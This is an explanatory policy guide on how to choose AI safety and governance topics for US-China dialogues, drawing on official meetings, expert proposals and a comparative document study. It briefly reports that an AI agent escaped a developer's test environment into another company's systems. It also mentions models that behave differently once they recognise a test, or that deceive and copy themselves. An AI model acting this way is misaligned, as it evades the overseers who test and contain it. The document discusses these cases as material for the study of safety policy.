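# How to choose AI safety and governance topics for US-China talks

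## US-China talks on AI since 2019 and who sets their agenda

The United States and China have the world's two leading artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and since 2019 people from both countries have met to discuss the dangers of the technology. Government officials hold some of these meetings, and scholars, scientists and retired officials, speaking only for themselves, hold others. They have discussed human control over nuclear weapons, the spread of powerful AI models to criminals and terrorists, and ways for one government to warn the other about a serious AI incident. One side had to propose each subject and the other had to accept it, while the two countries competed over AI and argued about American limits on the sale of AI chips to China.

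### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks into tracks. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between private citizens or groups, such as scholars, scientists and former officials. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some government officials take part.

In Track I talks, the two governments negotiate the agenda. Usually the leaders agree on a broad subject and the lead departments then settle the specific items, so the choice of department affects which items they discuss. Diplomats and national security officials ran the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over the American lead. His counterpart is He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade with the United States, and the two now discuss AI alongside tariffs.

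Most of what the public knows about the official agenda comes from Bessent. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no details of scope when it announced a new dialogue in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. Bessent initially described the aim as keeping powerful AI models away from people and groups outside any government. By September he also wanted a shared understanding of AI agents that escape their operators' control, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported. In November he added methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). There is no public account of how much of this agenda He Lifeng's team proposed, accepted or only listened to.

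US and Chinese officials hold nearly opposite views on global governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance and welcomed further talks with Washington (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). The United States would therefore object to an agenda item on worldwide AI rules, regardless of its content.

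The organizations that convene a Track II dialogue, typically a partner institution in each country, choose its topics, and funders sometimes have a say. Participants can discuss subjects that officials are not ready to discuss, and nothing they agree on binds either government. In Track 1.5 dialogues, the hosts still draft the agenda, but an official who dislikes an item can decline to attend, so hosts have reason to clear the topics with ministries beforehand.

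Private conveners can also set broad agendas. After an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy and AI, the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), a private American organization, published a consensus text that covers AI, tariffs, rare earths, market access and the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations that face export restrictions (NCUSCR, 2025). The delegations agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone. They left the trade disputes for the two governments to negotiate, and Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the dialogue.

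Ideas travel from unofficial talks to official ones, though this is hard to prove in any one case. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, which has long taken part in Track II talks on AI. On 12 May 2026 Xiao called a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and urged both sides to take up narrow subjects. The examples in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* include technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI-related incidents. Four months later the two presidents agreed on a line of communication for such incidents. American officials had by then proposed their own alert system. Xiao may have influenced the presidents, or may have seen early what both governments already wanted.

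### From Geneva to the September 2026 agreement

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Tsinghua center began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. The US and Chinese governments had no equivalent dialogue of their own for more than four years afterward.

Official talks grew out of a November 2023 meeting in San Francisco, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that it ended without a joint statement or a cooperation project, though the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese described it similarly.

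In November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

For more than a year after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the two governments dealt with AI mainly through disputes over chip exports and computing power, according to Geopolitechs. Trump and Xi then met in Beijing in mid-May 2026 and agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that Guo Jiakun announced the agreement on 19 May. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. In a television interview, Trump sounded doubtful about agreeing on guardrails with a competitor, but in the same answer he also wanted "some guardrails". Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks.

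They took about four months. Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026 for talks on trade and AI, which Bessent called successful, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a direct line for communicating about AI-related incidents (the incident channel). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the American announcement, which used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two commitments using the term "AI".

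### Why China's commerce ministry counted from September 2026

On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, told reporters that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) makes clear that He Yadong meant the first AI dialogue under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism, the series of trade talks in which Bessent and He Lifeng meet. The series began in 2025, and the New York meeting was its eighth round. The Geneva talks, which diplomats ran, took place more than two years before He Yadong's statement, before the series began.

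Fudan University instead counts Geneva as the first round of the intergovernmental dialogue, which is the natural reading for anyone who follows the foreign ministry. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Reuters correspondent Laurie Chen (2026) used a third starting point, Trump's return to office, and described the coming talks as the first official ones since then devoted only to AI. The New York agenda also included tariff reductions, a trade council and an investment council, so "devoted only to AI" describes the plan better than the event.

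AI entered the new official talks as one subject among several in a trade negotiation, so a dispute over tariffs could hold up an unrelated discussion of AI risk. The arrangement also has an advantage for AI, because Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and neither has to persuade a separate ministry to open new talks.

### The round due in November 2026

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' September announcements side by side. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese State Council promised it "in" November. Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent had already said he expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication during incidents.

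Shenzhen also hosted the APEC leaders' meeting on 18 and 19 November, and as the date approached, the officials' round became harder to distinguish from the presidents' meeting. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) called this "a new Shenzhen dialogue" in which the two sides would share testing methods.

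Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it always under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for stronger cooperation. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as counting this among the major achievements of the trip. The Xinhua report mentions neither this agreement nor a session of the dialogue. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but the evidence for a specific military commitment comes only from the American side.

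There is no known public report of a separate round of the dialogue in November, and so no list of attendees or topics. The latest report on the Shenzhen exchange, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), noted on 28 November 2026 that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Four days earlier, the caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri proposed that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system.

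Officials may have talked in Shenzhen without publishing a report. The two governments may instead regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which the loose American wording would allow. The round may also be late, as the talks promised in May were.

### What a poor choice of topics can cost

Official US-China meetings on AI are rare. From May 2024 to the end of September 2026, the two governments publicly reported two below the presidential level, in Geneva and New York, and the second also had to cover tariffs. The next scheduled opportunity is a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the presidents already have a set of import duty cuts and the future of a tariff truce to deal with there. If the two sides spend a meeting on an AI topic that leads nowhere, they may not get another chance for months.

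An unproductive first meeting can also end a series of talks. In Geneva, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, including chip export controls. Neither delegation could resolve the other's complaint at the meeting. The governments later agreed to a second round, but it never took place. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the Geneva meeting as stalled, and the Carnegie article *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) says that earlier dialogues "ended in failure".

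That verdict is probably too harsh. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with the nuclear statement six months later. This is hard to check because the presidents made the statement themselves at a different meeting, but the earlier talks could plausibly have contributed to it. Factors other than the agenda also worked against a second round. An American election followed within six months, and the new administration showed little interest in AI safety talks with China for more than a year.

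MacCarthy and Schonander draw a lesson for the new dialogue similar to Xiao Qian's. They would limit it to shared technical risks, such as cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. A narrow agenda still leaves many possible topics, and some of them are unimportant, touch on military secrets, or belong to an agency that will not take part in the talks. Topics can be chosen in seven steps: listing specific candidates, comparing the two countries' own documents for common ground, rating each topic's importance and feasibility, judging its political sensitivity, checking what discussing it would reveal to the other side, checking that a working channel exists for it, and deciding what talks on it should produce.

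## Drawing up a list of specific candidate topics

"AI safety" is too broad for an agenda item. Graham Webster and Ryan Hass wrote Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks, and before the Geneva session. They argued that when Americans and Chinese discuss "AI", the word can mean anything from self-driving cars, facial recognition and ChatGPT to autonomous weapons and a robot apocalypse. An agreement between two governments to talk about AI therefore settles very little about what they will discuss. After the November meeting, the White House described talks on the risks of advanced AI systems, while Xinhua reported only a dialogue between governments on AI.

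American law offers no narrower starting point. One definition of AI, in the *Definitions* section of the U.S. Code's chapter on the national AI initiative, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. Both film recommendation services and targeting software meet that definition.

Limiting the talks to AI "safety" still leaves a wide range of possible topics. In *AI: What Should Be Discussed?*, the Chinese scholars Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu (2024) put algorithmic bias, unemployment and the militarization of AI under the single heading of AI security. They observed that official talks tend to stall on sanctions and technology restrictions. They hoped that a clearer agenda, with discussion of how each side would respond in particular scenarios, would keep officials focused on common dangers.

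### The four parts of a specific topic

A candidate topic is specific enough to judge once it names the risk, the actor who causes it, the AI systems concerned, and the activity proposed for the talks.

The risk is the harm that both sides want to prevent, such as a blackout after an attack on a power grid. "Cybersecurity" is a field of work, not a specific harm, so two delegations can discuss it for a day with different harms in mind.

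The actor may be a criminal group, a government, or a company that makes a mistake. The choice of actor affects how freely officials can speak more than any other part of the topic. A government can discuss criminals who use AI to hack hospitals without admitting anything about itself, but it will say little about its own military hackers.

The available remedies depend on the system. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

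The activity is what the delegations would do, such as share information, define terms, or agree on a practice that each side will follow. Sharing information about a danger doesn't commit either side to anything, whereas an agreed practice may require companies or armed forces to change how they work.

It is easy to list a topic under the wrong actor. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian groups topics by type of risk. Under misuse by non-state actors, she suggests that the two countries identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Criminals would ignore a voluntary list, so the proposal makes sense mainly as a promise by the two governments about their own conduct, which is a much harder subject than cooperation against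 criminals.

### From "AI incidents" to an agenda item

The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September still needs to be made more specific. Berkowitz pointed out that they left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, American officials at the talks before the summit had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats. That proposal sets a level of severity but doesn't specify which types of incident it covers.

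Xiao lists several problems that such a channel could cover, including unexpected behavior by advanced models, large failures that affect critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities in AI systems. These would need different participants. Engineers can deal with a software flaw, but a failing power grid also concerns the agencies that oversee electricity.

A recent case helps narrow the risk. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. The risk here is that an AI agent leaves a developer's test environment and enters another organization's computers. The actor is a company that made a mistake and intended no harm, and the systems are advanced models that companies in either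 country are testing.

The activity remains. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed what he called "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The governments would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and postpone any negotiation over what each must disclose. Applied to this case, "AI incidents" becomes the following item:

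*Accidental break-ins by AI agents during company tests: the two sides review published cases and agree which facts a first warning should contain.*

Officials can now tell whom to send and what to prepare, and they will know at the end of the meeting whether they finished. They can also see which changes would make this a different item. If a criminal group directs the agent on purpose, police should attend. If the delegations plan a joint investigation, companies will have to hand over internal records. Most of the published cases may come from one country, and its delegation could then feel that it is on trial. Reviewing the same case together, including the Chinese model's part in containing it, would be less awkward than asking each side to admit to a case of its own.

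A list can include several versions of the same topic. For "incidents", the later tests may rule out a joint investigation but not a discussion of public facts, so it would be wasteful to drop the whole topic because one version failed.

### What each side's practitioners have proposed

Webster and Hass were among the first to propose specific items. They wanted the two governments to agree that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and to develop common expectations about how rigorously armed forces test AI systems before fielding them. They also proposed standards for sharing sensitive data, such as data on disease, and compatible ways to label or watermark the output of generative AI. They would have left out American export controls on advanced chips and China's use of machine learning for domestic surveillance.

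At about the same time, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, researchers at Tsinghua University, published a Chinese list. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later translated it as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Wang and Zhu expected more agreement on non-military topics than on military ones. Their proposals included a common text on the principles of AI governance, an exchange of methods for identifying AI-generated video and text, and joint work against crime and terrorism. They also wanted the two countries to avoid misusing export controls, one of the subjects Webster and Hass would have left out.

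In November 2024, Sun and Zhang divided their topics into two groups. "Technological safety" covers faults in the technology itself, such as bias, vulnerabilities and loss of control. "Application security" covers how people and states use the technology and how it affects society. Xiao's list of September 2026 uses three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as effects on employment. The categories help to spot gaps, but a heading like "malfunction", under which Xiao places testing before release, incident reporting and the classification of risks, is far too broad to serve as a topic.

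The American experts at the October discussion focused on what officials could do first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, how to test models that may behave differently once they recognize a test, and how to build closed test environments, or sandboxes, that can really contain a model. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He argued that governments lack the data for it and see the risks differently, so standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic.

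The table compares these five lists. It also includes the subjects that Bessent has raised in public.

| Topic | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | Bessent | Wang and Zhu; Sun and Zhang; Xiao |
| Military uses of AI | Webster and Hass; Bessent | Wang and Zhu; Sun and Zhang |
| Labeling or identifying AI-generated content | Webster and Hass | Wang and Zhu; Xiao |
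| Loss of control over AI systems | Bessent; Brookings panel | Sun and Zhang; Xiao |
| Methods for testing advanced models | Bessent; Brookings panel | Xiao |
| Communication about AI incidents | Bessent; Brookings panel | Xiao |
| General principles or guidelines | Brookings panel | Wang and Zhu |
| Standards for sharing sensitive data | Webster and Hass | None |
| Employment and retraining | None | Sun and Zhang; Xiao |
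| Discrimination by AI systems | None | Wang and Zhu; Sun and Zhang |
| Limits on export controls | None | Wang and Zhu |

The proposals match most closely on AI-generated content. Webster and Hass wanted compatible watermarks, Wang and Zhu wanted an exchange of identification methods and standards, and Xiao wanted watermarking technologies that work together. All three proposals cover roughly the same systems and activity.

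The proposals overlap less on military AI. Webster and Hass proposed common expectations for testing, while Wang and Zhu proposed that each side voluntarily explain its position on military uses and communicate with the other to prevent crises. Webster and Hass also saw human control over nuclear launch decisions as a possible early win. Wang and Zhu doubted that the major AI powers could soon agree on arms control in this area, and noted that Washington had removed a passage on human control of nuclear launches from its own declaration on military AI. Within a year, Biden and Xi affirmed the principle of human control. Their statement fell well short of an arms control agreement, so it does not quite prove Wang and Zhu wrong, but a list that left out the whole subject as hopeless would have missed it. It is therefore better to include difficult topics at this stage, without trying to guess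 their chances.

The lists also go out of date, and one from 2024 is a poor guide to a meeting in 2027 unless it is revised. Neither of the two oldest lists includes an exchange about AI incidents or a specific proposal on testing civilian models before release, though both subjects are prominent in 2026. AI agents began to escape from tests between 2024 and 2026.

The repetition warrants some caution. At least one author of every Chinese list works at Tsinghua, and Brookings published one of the American lists and hosted the discussion that produced the other. Part of the overlap may come from the Track II dialogue that Tsinghua and Brookings run together, whose participants have been listening to each other for years. The Chinese column also includes no officials. Xiao writes that Beijing has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the renewed dialogue, and that the United States has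 therefore shaped many of the proposed items. Official documents are a better guide to what each government would accept, and researchers have coded them for that purpose.

### Testing the wording in both languages

Two delegations can approve the same item and mean different things by it, most often because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists often use "safety" for protection against accidents and faults, and "security" for protection against an adversary. One sentence of Wang and Zhu's article uses *anquan* three times, and the English translation has "AI safety governance" for the first and "security fields" for the other two. A Chinese official who reads "AI safety" on an agenda may reasonably expect to discuss terrorism, political stability or foreign threats, while an American engineer may come prepared to discuss model failures.

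American usage is also inconsistent. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that Xiao reads as placing AI safety and security firmly within national security.

"Secure and controllable," a phrase Xi used in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, is harder to interpret. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the prospects for talks as a fellow at the research organization GovAI, warned in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* that such terms can serve different objectives. They may be meant to protect users, or to protect a country's technology industry and national security against foreign threats. A "controllable" AI system could therefore be one that its operators can direct and stop, or one that foreign companies and governments can't interfere with.

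The rest of Xi's speech somewhat supports the first reading, since he also called for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI to stay under human control. But the second reading is also plausible, because a Chinese vulnerability database had reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had banned its employees from using the model. An agenda item on "controllable AI" could lead one delegation to talk about runaway agents and the other about dependence on American software. Wording the item as "ways for an operator to stop an AI agent" would avoid this problem.

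The dialogue has two names, the Super Intelligence Dialogue in Washington and the AI dialogue in Beijing. According to CBS News (2026), the White House said both presidents had agreed to use the American term. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term. The reply politely left the matter open without confirming that China had adopted the term. The spokesperson added that the parties could seek consensus as AI develops.

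Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" has little to do with the scope of the talks. He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 29 September he ordered the executive branch to use the new term. For now the order gives super intelligence the existing legal definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), so the two terms cover the same systems in official American usage.

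AI developers typically reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Chinese writers make a similar distinction between superintelligence and current AI. Wang and Zhu used "super artificial intelligence" to describe fears of human extinction, which they thought had a touch of science fiction. A Chinese participant could therefore assume that a "super intelligence" item covers only future machines, not the models that companies sell today.

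The American definition may also change, because the order gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to send Trump draft legislation that defines the term. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the older words in any applicable setting, which could complicate a joint text. The simplest solution is for each government to keep its own title for the dialogue and for the item to name the systems it covers, for example "models that can write working attack software".

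A simple test can catch many of these problems. One translator translates the item into Chinese, and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back into English. If "AI safety testing" returns as "AI security inspection", the authors need to name the risk and the activity more precisely. The test will not catch a phrase that translates well but cannot be applied. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of" giving their companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel counts that promise as a failure because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

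Unofficial talks are a good place to settle definitions. Wang and Zhu suggested that the two countries begin with the standards, laws and governance papers each has already published, and work toward a common understanding of the technical concepts in them. Sun and Zhang wanted governments to authorize Track II meetings before official ones to clarify goals and disagreements. A Track II group could combine the two ideas by writing a short bilingual glossary of what each term includes and excludes, starting with "incident" for the incident channel.

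### Asking the public for topics

Academics and former officials wrote most of the lists above. People who build AI models, or who respond when a model causes damage, had little part in the writing. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI and governments have the power to act on it.

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel proposed to narrow that gap by public comment, the procedure by which an American agency invites anyone to submit written views. There was a recent precedent. After Trump and Xi met in May, Washington asked for comments on the planned US-China Board of Trade, including tariff changes on non-sensitive products. Kimmel would put three questions to companies, scientists and other experts:

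- Which AI safety efforts will be less successful without the other country's government?
- What early warning signs of future risks can people see in the latest open-weight models?
- Which good practices does industry already support that the two governments might endorse together?

The first question would do the most to improve a list, because it removes topics that each country can handle alone. Watermarking would stay on the list, since Webster and Hass argued that such systems will have limited effect if countries adopt them one at a time. Retraining workers would probably come off, since either government can do it without the other, though officials might still learn from comparing results. The second question would bring in evidence from people who work with new models, and could reveal risks not yet on any list. Answers to the third would come with some assurance that companies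 can carry out the practice, which think tank proposals usually lack.

Public comment would also bring in much material that is useless for talks. Companies would probably lobby over chip sales and Chinese competitors, and those with the most serious incidents to report have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose them publicly. Chinese officials could read everything submitted. Somebody would still have to turn hundreds of general worries into items that each specify a risk, an actor, a type of system and an activity. Kimmel's own poll, in which experts rated twelve topics, is a quicker way to compare topics already on a list, but it cannot add topics that Kimmel did not think to include.

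Kimmel addressed the proposal to Washington, but the expertise is outside government in both countries. If the United States alone collects topics this way, it will arrive with a longer and better-prepared list, and Beijing will have even more reason to see the agenda as American. Chinese officials could gather proposals from their own laboratories and universities, in public or in private, and exchange lists with the Americans before the meeting.

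## Comparing the two countries' own documents for common ground

The lists above show what scholars and former officials hope the two sides will discuss. Another way to find topics is to read what institutions in each country have already published about AI. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues made the most systematic attempt in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). They looked for risks that both countries describe similarly and remedies that both favor, and they set aside subjects too closely tied to existing US-China tensions.

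The method assumes published positions are a safe place to start. An official can repeat one to a foreign delegation without asking for new instructions, and the other side can read it in advance.

### How the study graded common ground

The team collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The American set included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Chinese set included regulations on recommendation algorithms, white papers by Alibaba and Tencent, and two AI laws drafted by legal scholars. It also included safety requirements from TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards.

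The researchers took 430 quotations (241 Chinese and 189 American) from these documents and tagged each with the risk or governance approach it described. They adapted their tags from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University, whose editors classify documents by risk, potential harm and governance strategy. They needed a single set of tags because institutions categorize the same danger differently. For example, a Chinese test for hazardous chemicals and an American policy on chemical weapons both concern what a dangerous model can do, even though they may have no words in common.

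The researchers then compared the American and Chinese quotations under each tag and graded the overlap by three rules:

- Strong: most or all of the material shows that the two countries understand the risk or approach in the same way.
- Moderate: the two understandings partly overlap, but there are key differences in how each country raises the subject.
- Weak: most of the evidence points to different understandings or different emphases.

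These rules measure only similarity, so a subject that each country mentions just a few times can earn a strong grade if the wording matches. A company white paper can also count as much as a regulation.

### What the two countries agree on

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
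| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that are hard to interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs such as data; liability; pilots and testbeds |

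The grades on risk are strong because the American and Chinese documents treat reliability and transparency similarly. NIST defines reliability as the ability of an item to perform as required without failure. China's industry ministry and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank linked to the ministry, use the word in much the same way. On transparency, both NIST and TC260 want users to know certain things about the system they are using.

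Seven of the eight risks received at least a moderate grade, compared with seven of the twelve governance approaches. Risks are probably easier to agree on because engineers in both countries read the same technical research, and describing a fault doesn't oblige anybody to fix it. But auditing or liability rules affect what companies must do and which agency has power over them. An agenda item about understanding a danger is therefore more likely to produce early agreement than one about a common rule, though the agreement will also be worth less.

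Siddiqui and colleagues discussed only the strong and moderate categories in detail, because they considered those the most promising for talks. They reported that the two countries differ over privacy and liability but explained little about how.

### Differences inside a moderate grade

"Dangerous capabilities" are things a model can do that bear on national security. The category has a single grade of moderate, although the overlap between the two countries' documents varies widely across the several subjects it covers.

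The researchers found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and some common ground on cyberattacks. They found little Chinese recognition of AI persuasion as a danger, while American AI companies worried about it openly. Chinese institutions showed some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but Americans discussed these risks far more. A delegation that reads only the overall grade would not know which of these topics to propose.

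Even where the two countries' documents overlap, on CBRN weapons, they differ on what to measure. Biden's order focused on how much further a weapon-maker could get with an AI system than with the internet alone, weighed against the system's defensive benefits. CAICT's tests included hazardous chemicals as one of more than 20 items, classified as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography.

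These approaches can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. A model that refuses every direct question about nerve agents but helps a user who splits the work into innocent-looking steps would do well on a check for prohibited content, even though it gives a weapon-maker real help. Another model could fail that check for repeating a few facts about toxic gases from a school textbook, which contain nothing new to a terrorist. If two delegations simply exchanged results, both could report that they test for chemical risks without learning whether the other's models are safe.

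A better agenda item would address the difference directly: *each side explains how its tests show whether a model helps an untrained person make a chemical weapon.*

The Chinese position was also changing during the study. TC260 mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in one 2024 draft of a safety standard, then removed the passage from a later draft. The committee's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* dates to September 2024, came too late for the study to include. TC260 warned in the framework that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain such weapons, a concern close to the American one about added help.

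Biden's order and TC260's requirements both dealt with AI that could help people attack computer systems. But the US also worried about helping its rivals, and a separate executive order restricted American investment that could advance the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern", meaning China. The two governments can agree that criminals should not have these tools, even though the US is also trying to keep them from China.

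### How far to trust the grades

Siddiqui and colleagues did not report a formal measure of inter-coder reliability, which shows how often people agree when they tag the same passages independently. This matters because both the tags and the grades require judgment. For example, the team graded overlap on interpretability as moderate because American institutions seemed more hopeful about technical remedies, while Chinese ones presented opaque algorithms as an inherent problem. Another reader could reasonably see that as only a difference in tone and grade the overlap as strong.

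A later project shows one way to check this kind of work. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Georgetown piloted the use of language models to classify more than 950 AI governance documents, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains. They first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small trial that still gives readers some idea of the error rate. Using the same method to produce a better US-China comparison would first require someone to assemble a comparable set of Chinese documents. The project's documents come from AGORA, and most of them are English-language texts from American government bodies, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*.

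The mix of sources in Siddiqui's study is a more serious problem than the missing statistic. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, or 85 percent. On the Chinese side, companies supplied 115 of 241, almost half, while state and Communist Party bodies together supplied 82. In many categories the study therefore compares the American government with Chinese companies. For example, the strong grade for using AI to improve safety is based on Biden's order and on documents from Tencent, the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and CAICT. A Treasury official who raises the subject with He Lifeng cannot assume that Tencent's white paper represents He's view.

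Biden's order is also no longer in force, because Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the date on the study's policy paper. This affects some grades much more than others. The American evidence on convening stakeholders came largely from the order, as did much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities. The evidence on transparency and reliability comes from NIST's framework, which remained in place. The new administration may hold similar views on the subjects that relied on the order, but this would need to be checked.

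Looser methods can give a more optimistic picture. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders in both countries, and concludes that experts on both sides were worried about AI escaping human control. Its Chinese examples include TC260's instruction that companies be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.

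Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic. Their evidence shows that such concern exists in both countries, but not how common it is, because they did not collect statements from people who dismiss the risk. Siddiqui and colleagues began with documents on AI policy in general and found the same concern much less prominent in China. Their result is more useful for choosing topics, since a delegation needs to know what the other government will discuss, not just that some of the country's scientists are worried.

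### Whether agreement is a reason to talk

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. This problem is more than a gap in their data, because a meeting may add nothing if both governments already believe something and act on it.

The two countries' documents overlap strongly on convening stakeholders, but this would make a poor agenda item because each government can consult its own companies without the other's help. Reliability is a better topic, but only for certain activities. A joint statement in favor of reliability would change nothing, because companies already want their products to work. A common method for measuring it could save developers from testing the same product twice, so the study recommends that the two sides discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing.

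Watermarking received only a moderate grade, but it may need talks more than either of those subjects does. As Webster and Hass pointed out, the two countries' systems have to be compatible, and agreement in principle doesn't make them so.

Some of the best reasons to talk arise where the two countries' positions differ. A list of only the strong and moderate categories might have missed the incident channel, one of the two commitments that Trump and Xi made in September 2026, because the closest category is probably information disclosure, which received a weak grade. None of the study's eight risk categories covers military uses of AI, although the presidents of both countries have twice discussed human control over military decisions.

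A grade is therefore most useful for deciding how to begin a discussion. Where overlap is strong, the organizers should ask what the countries would gain by acting together, much as Kimmel does in the first question for public comment. Where it is moderate, they should find exactly where the countries differ and put that on the agenda, as in the chemical weapons example. Where it is weak, they should hold a modest first session in which each delegation explains its position, rather than drop an important topic.

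### Updating the comparison for late 2026

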